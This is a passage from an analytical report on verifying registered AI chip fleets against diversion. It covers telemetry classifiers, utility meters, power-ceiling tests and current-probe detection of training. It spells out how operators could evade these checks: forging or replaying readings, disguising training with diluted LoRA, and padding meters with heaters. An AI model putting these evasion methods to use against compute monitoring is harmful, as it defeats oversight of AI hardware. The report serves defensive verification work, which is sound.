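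They collected nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip. The runs included training models, running finished models, scientific calculations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and leaving the chip idle. A majority vote of 400 decision trees then classified each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, and it mislabeled about 3% of the stretches without training as training.

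In the harder part of the study, the researchers spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier on the new examples. They slowed the chip's clock, mixed a little training into a lot of inference, imitated the rhythm of cryptocurrency mining, and padded the work with pauses. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Disguises absent from its training data are a better test, and its results on those varied more. It still caught at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families of disguise, but only about 43% for the hardest. In that family, the evader had studied the previous classifier's inner workings, then used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small add-on to a model, and diluted the training heavily with other work.

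These numbers are impressive for readings that cost nothing to collect, but they don't apply to detecting decoys. The researchers are optimistic mainly because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, so a secret trainer has extra energy use to hide. A decoy fleet's operator, by contrast, wants to show more activity than there is, and can buy the electricity. It doesn't need to disguise the work either, because it can train a real model on public data and delete the result. The classifier would correctly label this as training. The 98.2% measures how well the readings separate training from other work, not useful work from pointless work.

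The method would still catch a careless operator, such as one that declares a large training run while its chips mine cryptocurrency. Catching this requires tracking how the readings change over time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training setups on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so a single average would not have distinguished them from training.

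No experiment used more than eight GPUs in one server, while a site like the invented one has 1,250 servers. The researchers think training across many servers will probably remain highly distinctive because it requires so much communication. That seems plausible, but they haven't tested it.

### Invented and replayed readings

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari write that without protection, an adversary who controls the software "simply returns forged values".

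The verifier receives each reading as a number in a message. The service may identify which customer's account sent it, but it can't determine whether a chip produced the number or a program made it up. An administrator can change what the driver or the agent reports, or replace the agent with another program that sends messages in the same format. The operator can also record readings from a busy chip and send them again later, or under another chip's name, so it doesn't have to work out what realistic readings look like. The operator's server also writes the date on each message, so the date doesn't expose a replayed recording.

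A location check resists replay because the chip has to sign a new random number each time. Telemetry could have the same protection. Rahman and Tajdari list what a dependable system would need:

- a route for the readings that the operator's software can't alter, for example through verified firmware on the GPU
- a signature on the readings from a key held in hardware, together with a new random number so that old readings don't pass as current
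- proof that the monitoring program itself is the genuine one

Fleet Intelligence provides some of this for identity on newer chips but, as far as its documentation shows, none of it for utilization. Some researchers are trying to do without such guarantees. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Monfared and colleagues on timing and memory signals that stay informative even when the verifier can't trust the server.

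For the invented fleet, utilization readings therefore add little to an identity check. The 4,000 missing chips can't sign anything at the site. If they are Blackwell chips, each one fails the daily attestation, so the verifier learns of the gap without looking at utilization. If the operator has stand-ins that hold the missing chips' keys and can pass attestation, it can also send fake readings for all 4,000. Signed telemetry might not stop this, since a stand-in that has a chip's key might be able to sign fake readings.

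Invented readings have to agree with measurements from outside the server, which makes them harder to maintain. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its readings with those of the GPU over 49 runs. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt that the GPU reported went with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The plug also detected activity that the GPU's counters missed. Several of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, so the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80. The test covered only one desktop, and individual readings scattered a good deal around the trend, but a current probe that the verifier owns could detect such activity in a data center.

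### Idle for ordinary reasons

Now suppose that the readings are genuine and low. The operator may simply have bought chips faster than it can use them.

TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider report, based on internal emails, that Amazon put racks of AI chips in warehouses because some of its US sites didn't yet have enough power to run them. Amazon's cloud division expected to take in about $5 billion worth of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August 2026, and roughly $3 billion more every month after that. One team complained that there was no clear forecast for installing them all. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they were complete and at the data center. A spokesperson defended the new approach as "best business practice".

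The quantities are large compared with those in the smuggling cases. The GB300s Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 per chip. At that price, $5 billion would buy around 110,000 chips, more than twice the 50,000 that Nvidia reportedly couldn't find at Megaspeed. The estimate is rough, since a rack contains more than GPUs and Amazon presumably pays a different price, and the report doesn't say what share of the racks went into storage. But a rule that treated uninstalled chips as diverted would have flagged Amazon, one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

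Weak demand, like a shortage of power, can leave an honest operator's chips idle. For example, a rental company may have no customers for a new hall of servers. In late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply after years in which buyers took everything they could get.

Chips in use also have idle periods. Operators keep spare capacity for busy hours and for replacing faulty machines, and a job may leave chips waiting for data. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence customers custom alerts for low utilization, which suggests that idle chips are a familiar problem. Missing readings can have an innocent explanation too. If DCGM stops working on a server, the agent can no longer report properly on the GPUs there, though it may still report on other parts of the machine.

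### What an idle-looking site should trigger

Because honest idleness is common, a low reading is weak evidence of a decoy. Suppose that 2% of sites run decoys, that 90% of those look idle, and that 30% of honest sites look idle too. Out of 1,000 sites, 20 run decoys and 18 of them look idle. Of the 980 honest sites, 294 look idle. The probability that an idle-looking site runs a decoy is then

18 / (18 + 294) ≈ 5.8%

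So about 94% of the flags would fall on honest operators. A flag still roughly triples the probability that an operator is dishonest, but only from 2% to 6%.

All three inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 10% of honest sites looked idle, the probability would rise to about 16%. If half of them did, as might happen during a glut, it would fall below 4%. The result also depends on what the verifier already knows about a site. Among companies with a 20% chance of running a decoy, perhaps because they have refused inspections, an idle-looking site would be a decoy 43% of the time.

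The weakest assumption is that 90% of decoy sites look idle, because operators can change that share. Once they know that low utilization attracts attention, they can run synthetic load or invent readings. If only 10% of decoy sites looked idle, the probability that an idle-looking site is a decoy would drop to 0.7%, below the 2% for sites in general. Looking idle would then be a mild sign of honesty, since honest operators wouldn't bother to hide idle chips.

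A flag should therefore lead to questions and a simple test, not straight to a penalty or a halt in shipments. The verifier can ask why the chips are idle and check the answer with someone else. A utility could confirm that a grid connection is late, and a customer could confirm when its contract starts. If the chips are still in boxes, the verifier can use the plug-in test that would have exposed the Super Micro replicas.

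For installed chips, the verifier can choose some at random and ask the operator, at short notice, to run a specified computation on all of them at once. An operator that has just reported idle chips has little basis to object that customers need them. The chips have to run at the same time because otherwise one working chip could do the job of several missing ones. If 90% of the flagged decoy sites fail this test, and 2% of the flagged honest sites fail it because of faults or muddled records, then about 16 decoy sites and 6 honest ones fail, and a site that fails has roughly a 73% chance of running a decoy. The verifier would have 22 sites to visit in person instead of 312. The gain would be smaller if operators who are good at one kind of deception are also good at the other.

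Real chips held back for onward shipment would pass, since they work. Readings from individual chips can help find them, but a long idle spell doesn't prove that a chip is being held back. Customers reserve whole blocks of chips for months, and an unsold block can sit idle for just as long. If the operator of 10,000 chips instead assigned jobs at random each day and left 30% idle, the chance that a particular chip stayed idle for 30 days running would be 0.3^30, which is practically zero. A group of chips that never runs jobs is still a reason to test the same serial numbers again at irregular intervals, because the chips will stop responding once someone ships them.

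## Comparing a site's electricity use with its registered chips

An operator can invent a utilization reading but usually can't alter the electricity company's meter, so power is one of the better checks on a registered fleet. However, the expected meter reading is hard to work out because it depends on how many of the chips are in use and how heavily they are loaded.

### The power balance

A site's expected power is a short sum:

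site power = PUE × (busy chips × busy power + idle chips × idle power + installed chips × server overhead)

Server overhead is what the rest of the server draws per chip. With all 10,000 chips of the invented fleet in place and 70% of them busy, the site draws

1.25 × (7,000 × 600 W + 3,000 × 80 W + 10,000 × 300 W) = 1.25 × 7.44 MW = 9.3 MW

With 4,000 chips gone and the other 6,000 busy all the time, it draws

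1.25 × (6,000 × 600 W + 6,000 × 300 W) = 1.25 × 5.4 MW = 6.75 MW

An operator that declares 70% occupancy is then 2.55 MW short, or 27%, and any utility meter would reveal it.

But the operator also chooses what occupancy to declare. The intact fleet draws 4.75 MW when every chip is idle and 65 kW more for each percentage point of occupancy, so it would draw 6.75 MW at about 31%. An operator with 4,000 missing chips could declare 31% occupancy and match the meter reading. The operator would look like a company that had bought more chips than it could rent out, which is believable after the oversupply that The Information described in late 2026.

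| Share of the chips on site that are busy | 10,000 chips on site | 6,000 chips on site |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 MW | 2.85 MW |
| 31% | 6.75 MW | 4.05 MW |
| 70% | 9.3 MW | 5.58 MW |
| 100% | 11.25 MW | 6.75 MW |

Any reading between 4.75 and 6.75 MW fits both fleets. A higher reading exceeds what 6,000 chips could draw on these figures, though other equipment could account for the difference. A lower reading means some chips are missing or the operator has switched some servers off. Within that range, the verifier can't use the total to tell missing chips from idle ones without knowing the occupancy independently.

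Suppose the verifier does know the occupancy, because customers confirm that they used 6,000 chips around the clock. An intact fleet would then be at 60% occupancy and draw 8.65 MW. The meter reads 6.75 MW, which is lower by the 1.9 MW that 4,000 idle chips and their share of the servers would have drawn. But an honest operator that turns off idle servers to save electricity would produce the same reading as one that has sold them to a smuggler, so even with good customer records, the test works only if idle servers stay switched on.

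The verifier could avoid this problem by setting the occupancy itself. If it asks the operator to run every registered chip at full load for an hour, the intact site should reach 11.25 MW, while the site with 6,000 chips can't exceed 6.75 MW unless other equipment draws the extra power. The test would interrupt customers' work, so a verifier would probably test one hall at a time or choose a period when the operator says demand is low.

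A year of electricity bills can serve as a weaker version of the same test. Honest sites with modest average occupancy still have busy days, so a peak power draw that never exceeds 6.75 MW in twelve months is a reason to ask for the full-load test.

### What real chips draw

The invented chips draw 600 watts whenever they are busy, but the power draw of real chips varies a great deal. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, roughly the most it should draw under sustained load. The chips drew 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test.

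Ordinary AI work took less power. The laboratory's servers each hold four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts. When one server answered prompts with a large language model, its power levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts, however fast the prompts arrived. The power draw of sixteen servers training an image generator swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, compared with a combined rating of 56. Vercellino and colleagues also cite Latif and colleagues, who measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts on a server with eight H100s that the manufacturer rates at 10.2.

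Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate a year of operation at a whole site. With every server in use, and excluding cooling, a site that trained and adapted models peaked at 73% of its rated power, and one that answered prompts peaked at 80%. A verifier who multiplied the number of registered chips by their rated power would therefore greatly overestimate the site's power use, and would wrongly accuse honest operators of hiding about a quarter of their fleet.

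The gap can be wider on newer chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran four image-recognition models on servers with eight Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, using the fastest settings each time.

| Work, at full speed | B200 (rating 1,000 W) | B300 (rating 1,100 W) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large, running | 97% | 95% |
| EfficientNet-B4, running | 65% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, running | 80% | 53% |
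| ConvNeXt-Base, running | 76% | 36% |
| ViT-Large, training | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, training | 58% | 46% |

A customer who rented a B300 for an hour would have drawn about 400 watts with one model and 1,050 with another, though both hours count equally towards occupancy. Zand and colleagues attribute the low readings to task size. ViT-Large runs a few very large multiplications on the chip, while ConvNeXt-Base runs many small ones with gaps in between. They sampled power on only one of the eight chips, using the chip's own sensor, but error seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

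Operators also limit power on purpose. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW site where their employer, Meta, runs about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta's planners found that capping chips at 80% of that and installing more of them would get the most computing from a fixed electricity supply. The site's capacity works out to about 1,800 watts per chip, including cooling, storage and networks.

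*EasyRider* (2026) cites Nvidia's commonly used figure of 120 kilowatts for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, when it does 4-bit arithmetic. This works out to about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rack's other equipment. The 120-kilowatt figure is a round number for one demanding kind of work, so a verifier should treat it as close to a maximum.

This variation gives the operator of the invented fleet another excuse. If the busy chips averaged 309 watts instead of 600, all 10,000 chips could be present at 70% occupancy and the site would still draw 6.75 MW. An average of 309 watts is 44% of the H100's rated maximum, which is within the range that Zand and colleagues measured on the B300. The verifier therefore needs some idea of what the customers were running, as well as the occupancy.

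Idle power matters as much as busy power. In the simulated training site, average power rose almost linearly from 2.38 MW at 20% occupancy to 5.91 MW at 80%. Extrapolating gives about 1.2 MW for an empty site and 7.1 MW for a full one. If someone removed 40% of those servers and ran the rest constantly, the site would draw about 4.3 MW, the same as the intact site at 52% occupancy. In the invented fleet, the matching figure was 31%. Missing chips are easier to pass off as idle ones when idle servers draw less power. The simulation counts only accelerators and processors, so real idle servers draw more than the simulated ones, and many sites probably fall between 31% and 52%.

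PUE adds a smaller uncertainty. Vercellino and colleagues write that computing equipment can account for as much as 90% of a site's load, which implies a PUE of about 1.11. Meta planned for 2.7 MW of computing and 0.3 MW of cooling and other machinery on each main switchboard, which gives the same ratio. With a PUE of 1.11 instead of 1.25, the intact invented fleet would draw 8.3 MW at 70% occupancy. PUE also varies with the weather, and short summer peaks at Meta's site exceeded the planned allowance for cooling. But no PUE can explain the shortfall for the operator that declared 70%, because the computing equipment alone should draw 7.44 MW and the meter for the whole site reads only 6.75 MW.

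### Where to put the meter

Measuring power closer to the chips removes some of these excuses. At Meta's site, power enters through main switchboards of about 3 MW, with three in each hall. It then passes through smaller switchboards to panels of up to 197.5 kW, each feeding several racks. A verifier could measure at any of these levels, or at the server.

| Meter | Usual owner | What it could show in the invented fleet | What it leaves unclear |
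|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Electricity company | 6.75 MW where the declaration implies 9.3 | Occupancy, other tenants, generators on the site |
| Building or hall | Landlord or operator | A hall with far too little load | Other tenants in the hall, and which racks are idle |
| Panel or rack | Landlord or operator | Racks that draw nothing | Storage and network equipment on the same panel |
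| Server | Operator, unless the verifier installs its own | Absent or off (0 kW), idle (3 kW) or fully busy (7.2 kW) | Chips missing from inside a working server |

The meter at the grid connection is the easiest to trust but the least informative. If the hypothetical site shares its connection with a tenant that draws 10 MW, a 25% rise in the tenant's load would make up for the power that 4,000 missing chips would have drawn. The verifier would therefore also need the tenant's readings, which the tenant may not want to share. An on-site generator causes the opposite error, because its power bypasses the grid meter and makes a correctly registered fleet look too small.

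Landlords can help check a tenant's total power draw, but Vercellino and colleagues note that data centers which rent out space often can't see much of what happens in individual racks or servers. A landlord might confirm that a tenant drew 6.75 MW last month without knowing which racks drew it.

Power readings from each server mostly distinguish absent chips from idle ones. If the operator had removed whole servers, 500 of the hypothetical site's 1,250 would read zero. The operator could avoid those zeros by taking three or four chips out of every server and leaving the servers running. A server with five busy chips and three missing ones draws 5.4 kilowatts, about the same as a full server with four or five chips busy. A full-load test would expose the missing chips, because the server could not reach the 7.2 kilowatts that a full server draws.

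Most servers already have power sensors, but these belong to the operator. The server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) has a small management computer that reports total power once a second, with separate figures for the processor, memory and fans. The rest of the total includes power supply losses and parts that aren't measured separately. The operator may be able to alter these readings as easily as utilization readings, and they can also be wrong without any dishonesty. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated consumption, an error that would favor the operator in a search for missing chips. Meta corrects the readings with sensors at the panels.

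A verifier that wants server readings it can trust has to install meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, and protecting them with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. The readings would be used to count chip-hours, the hours during which chips were active. According to the paper, a whole data center is fairly easy to measure with a few standard meters. Measuring every chip might mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of devices, one between each chip and its power supply. To protect the operator's secrets, inspectors could read the meters' records on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

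Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. This suits their main worry, an operator that runs more computation than it admits and needs a low meter reading to hide it. Because a decoy fleet's operator needs a high reading instead, an inspector checking for decoys should look downstream of the meter for equipment that doesn't belong there, such as heaters or racks of old servers running at full power.

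### The ceiling test

A simpler test needs no meter at all. A site can't run more chips than its electricity supply allows:

running chips ≤ supply / (PUE × power per chip, including its share of the server)

A busy chip in the invented fleet needs 1.125 kW of supply, so a site with a 6 MW connection could run at most 5,333 of them constantly. At 70% occupancy it could support about 6,450, so a declaration of 10,000 chips at that occupancy would be false regardless of sensor readings. The operator could again claim that most chips are idle, since 6 MW is enough for all 10,000 if no more than 19% are ever busy at once.

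This test needs only a contract or a planning document, and it could have exposed the Taiwanese order for 130 servers. But it can't confirm that chips are present, because a building with a 20 MW connection may be empty.

A verifier who adds up the ratings of a site's electrical panels can overestimate the site's maximum power supply. At Meta's site, the panels under a switchboard can have a combined rating higher than the switchboard can deliver, because they never all run at their limits together. Backup generators or an on-site power plant can raise the real maximum above the grid connection's capacity, at least for a while.

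For large sites, a verifier may not need documents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose using electricity to find undeclared data centers, because satellites can see transmission lines and substations, and burying a line is slow and conspicuous. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more, but don't count on it for sites of 1,000 or fewer. The 4,000 chips missing from the invented fleet fall between these sizes. Running constantly at their new site, they would draw about 4.5 MW, which an ordinary factory could easily use.

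People also apply the ceiling test to whole companies and countries, with rougher results. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, an essay hostile to the AI industry, Zitron (2026) cites a source saying that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips. He calculates from the mix of chip models that they amounted to 1.993 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg later reported that about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips. Zitron concludes that much of the industry's announced capacity doesn't exist yet, and that buyers take years to install what Nvidia sells them.

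The two figures are roughly consistent. Two gigawatts divided by 2.2 million chips is about 900 watts per chip. Zitron describes most of the chips as H100s and H200s, and an eight-chip H100 server is rated at nearly 1,300 watts per chip before any cooling. The 900 watts looks more like an average rating for the chips alone, in which case the sites would need considerably more than 2 gigawatts to run them all at full load. Zitron also couldn't confirm whether the count included chips set aside for OpenAI. A verifier estimating the number of chips from the same 2 gigawatts would get 2.2 million at 900 watts each, but only 1.2 million if they were all GB200s in 120-kilowatt racks.

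Chips above the ceiling aren't necessarily in the wrong country, either. They may be in storage, like the Amazon racks that TechSpot described.

National electricity totals are too coarse to show how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" reached China illegally through 2025, meaning enough chips of any model to match that many H100s. If they were all H100s and each drew as much power as a chip in the invented fleet, they would need between 0.33 and 1.8 gigawatts. The world's data centers averaged about 47 gigawatts in 2024, based on the annual total that Vercellino and colleagues quote. Even the high estimate is under 4% of that, and smugglers presumably spread the chips over many sites. Newer chips would need less power, since Ardestani and colleagues put the GB200's performance per watt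 at twice the H100's. The test works better when the claimed chips would need a lot of power compared with what the place uses, as with Company-1's purchases in Thailand.

### How much computation a power reading can hide

All of this assumes that the operator isn't deliberately adjusting its workload to produce the expected power readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies an operator that does this to hide other computation alongside a declared job, and examines how much it could hide from a verifier with a perfect power meter.

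They start from a simple relation:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power on the meter, F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of computation. The verifier sees only P. A million operations per second at 2 units of energy each give the same reading as two million at 1 unit, so one reading fits many workloads. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the operator can change r at any time.

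How much room this leaves depends on how far r can vary. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on an A100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than Blackwell, by multiplying large tables of numbers under 60 combinations of conditions:

- The number format changed the energy per operation 13.5-fold. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers cost the most and on 8-bit whole numbers the least.
- The data changed it 1.88-fold. Multiplying zeros is cheap because few transistors have to switch, while numbers chosen to flip as many as possible are expensive.
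- Where the chip kept the data in its memory changed it by only 4%, though programs that move more data would probably show a larger effect.

The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock speed and voltage, but assumed from general physics that these could change the energy per operation by another factor of about 1.5. Across the combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), roughly a 25-fold difference.

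Idle power also varied, from 63 watts for a cold chip with no program loaded to as much as 96 watts for one that had just finished heavy work. In the invented fleet, a 33-watt spread across the 3,000 idle chips would change the site total by about 0.12 MW, which is small compared with the 2.55 MW shortfall. The uncertainty matters more to someone looking for hidden computation, because any power within that range could have run secret work.

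The largest amount that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same time, is the smaller of two limits:

β(h) = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F_max), (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. The declared job could use between r_low and r_high of energy per operation, and a hidden operation uses at least r_hidden. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about idle power, F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared number format, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden job's format.

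The limit on the left of the comma comes from energy. The operator runs the declared job using as little energy as possible, lets the verifier assume that it used much more, and uses the difference for secret work. A larger declared job makes this difference larger. The limit on the right comes from time, since hidden work has to fit into whatever the declared job leaves free. With the measured values, the energy and time limits are about 2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h). They are equal when the declared job uses 42% of the chip, and β is then 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes at twice the speed of the declared job's 16-bit numbers.

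So the verifier can't rule out that the chip did more hidden work than it could have done in total in the declared format. This worst case gives the operator every advantage at once, and perhaps no real program could achieve it. To see how close a real cheat could come, the researchers built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one containing hidden work. The most successful cheat hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

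Extra knowledge brings the bound down, and each condition below comes on top of the ones before it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared job really used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| It has rerun the declared job on its own hardware and measured the energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two pieces of a language model that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
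| The chip was warm and loaded throughout, so its idle power falls in a narrower range | 0.059 |

Lowering the bound to 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues write that no deployable method for observing it exists. Without one, the bound stays at about 1. Lowering it further to 0.071 relies on an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, which no instrument can confirm. The measurements also come from single A100s, read through the chip's own energy counter. Nobody has worked out the bound for a building full of chips, where the operator can also choose how to spread the work among them.

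The more important limit for detecting a decoy fleet is that Kimpson and colleagues assume throughout that the declared computation really ran, which they say a power meter can't confirm. That assumption is reasonable for their question, which is what else the chips did, but a decoy fleet puts it in doubt. Their test also flags a site only when it uses more energy than its declared work could explain, and a site with 4,000 missing chips uses less. Even at 0.059, then, the bound doesn't show that any declared operation took place.

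If the energy per operation can vary 25-fold, as these measurements suggest, an operator can keep a chip warm with a small amount of wasteful arithmetic as easily as with a large amount of useful work. But the operator can't push a chip far past its rated power. If the 6,000 remaining chips in the invented fleet were H100s running at their full 700 watts, the site would draw 7.5 MW. To reach the declared 9.3 MW, the operator would have to add 1.8 MW of load elsewhere in the building. Electric heaters could add that load, and a meter that records only totals wouldn't reveal them, so the verifier would have to examine how the load changes from one second to the next.

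## Telling AI work from synthetic load by its power pattern

The power draw of working accelerators can look quite different from that of heaters from one second to the next, because AI work speeds up and slows down in characteristic ways. Three studies from 2026 tested how well a verifier could read those changes with its own instruments. All three dealt with operators that hide training, so their results have to be reinterpreted for the opposite case, an operator that fakes it.

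### Why the load varies

Training runs in short iterations. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data and computes how the model's internal numbers should change. The chips then exchange and average their results, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange is over. A chip draws close to its rated power while it computes and can fall almost to idle power while it communicates. Thousands of chips do this in lockstep, so the load of the whole building rises and falls with them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in power readings from a large training job, where most of the variation came at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second.

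Accounts differ on how deep the dips are. *EasyRider* puts the drop at about 80% for an H100, so a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models training power with a typical drop of about 30% and computation filling 55% to 80% of each cycle.

A briefer dip shows up even on a single chip during the optimizer update, the step in each iteration that applies the computed changes to the model. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step does the most to set training apart.

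Inference has no such regular rhythm. The chip processes each prompt in a burst of heavy arithmetic (prefill), then generates the answer piece by piece (decode), which depends more on memory speed. Prompts arrive whenever users send them, and the serving software keeps adding and removing requests. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), inference may also use smaller groups of synchronized servers, which would make the power swings smaller.

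A program that multiplies the same two tables of numbers forever has no phases, so its power draw should be nearly constant once the chip has warmed up.

At the grid connection, however, a large inference site may look almost as steady. Suppose that 875 of the invented fleet's 1,250 servers are busy, and that each one's power fluctuates by 20% around its average, independently of the others. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the total varies by only 20% / √875, or about 0.7%. The daily rise and fall in demand would still be visible, but an operator can imitate it by turning a heater up and down. To check declared inference, a verifier therefore needs to measure much closer to the chips.

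### Recognizing work from a chip's supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. The verifier, not the operator, would own such a probe.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 freely downloadable language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 250 came from 25 non-AI loads, including sorting, copying memory, several endless matrix multiplications and an idle chip. A classifier first separated AI work from other loads, then training from inference. It used 30 features, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, none of which depended on the size of the current. On models it hadn't been trained on, its classification was correct 97% of the time.

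That figure pools all three classes, but a verifier looking for decoys mainly needs to know how often non-AI work passed as AI work. The classifier got about 32 of the 930 recordings wrong, so even if every error had been on a non-AI recording, it would still have recognized 87% of the non-AI recordings. The crude loads therefore did look different from AI work, even though AI work consists largely of matrix multiplication, but nobody had designed these loads to resemble AI work.

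The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods that slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for diluted LoRA, which was also the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect.

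An extra rule that searches for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. The rule measures the depth of the deepest dip:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

A chip that pauses also produces a dip, so the rule also checks the frequencies within the dip. During an optimizer update, more than half of the signal lies below 10 kHz, while an idle chip gives mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. The dips from a fake workload that alternates arithmetic with sleep would therefore probably fail this check. Gargiulo and Kulp used the rule only to find training that the classifier had mistaken for inference, so this prediction is based only on how the rule works.

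The study used a single chip, and its inference recordings covered only prefill. The probe also doesn't register steady current, so the verifier would need another instrument to measure how much power the chip draws. But a practical device could sample much more slowly than the one in the study, since accuracy was still about 95% at about 38,000 samples a second.

### Following the training rhythm at the site's meter

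Probing every chip in the hypothetical fleet would take 10,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined what a single meter for the whole facility could detect. In separate work, they calculated how much hidden computation could go undetected at a given power reading, but here they ignored total energy and looked only for the regular rise and fall in power that training produces.

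The beat is hard to find because it wanders. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole job. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a drifting tone. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame, and looks for the best continuous path:

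V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz. L is the logarithm of how far the signal at that frequency rises above the typical level in its frame. The penalty λ, set to 1, discourages paths that jump in frequency between frames. Training produces a path that stays well above the typical level, so its V is high. The best path for inference only links random fluctuations, so its V is low.

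In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of training traces however much the rhythm drifted, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of inference traces. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection dropped to 33%. Existing instruments may be too slow. At Meta's 83,000-chip site, Ardestani and colleagues describe a polling system that reads critical equipment every three seconds at best.

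Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the work per iteration helped much. The best version hid 73% of five-minute stretches, but the tracker still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that version also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

The power traces are all synthetic. The training model is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real traces. I trust the tracker's ability to follow a strong, drifting rhythm more than the exact detection rates, which depend on how noisy real inference is.

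### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

A classifier trained on examples may fail on work unlike those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the operator's declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the chip does something that doesn't resemble the recordings.

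Kimpson put a current probe on one H200 and collected 23.4 hours of readings while the chip ran a small language model. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson fitted a statistical monitor to recordings of these three activities alone and used separate recordings to set its alarm threshold. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training inside declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, but this count includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already sounding when the training began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

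The method depends entirely on the recordings. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the model but kept it in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked unusual, which pushed the threshold up, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have assumed that nothing was wrong.

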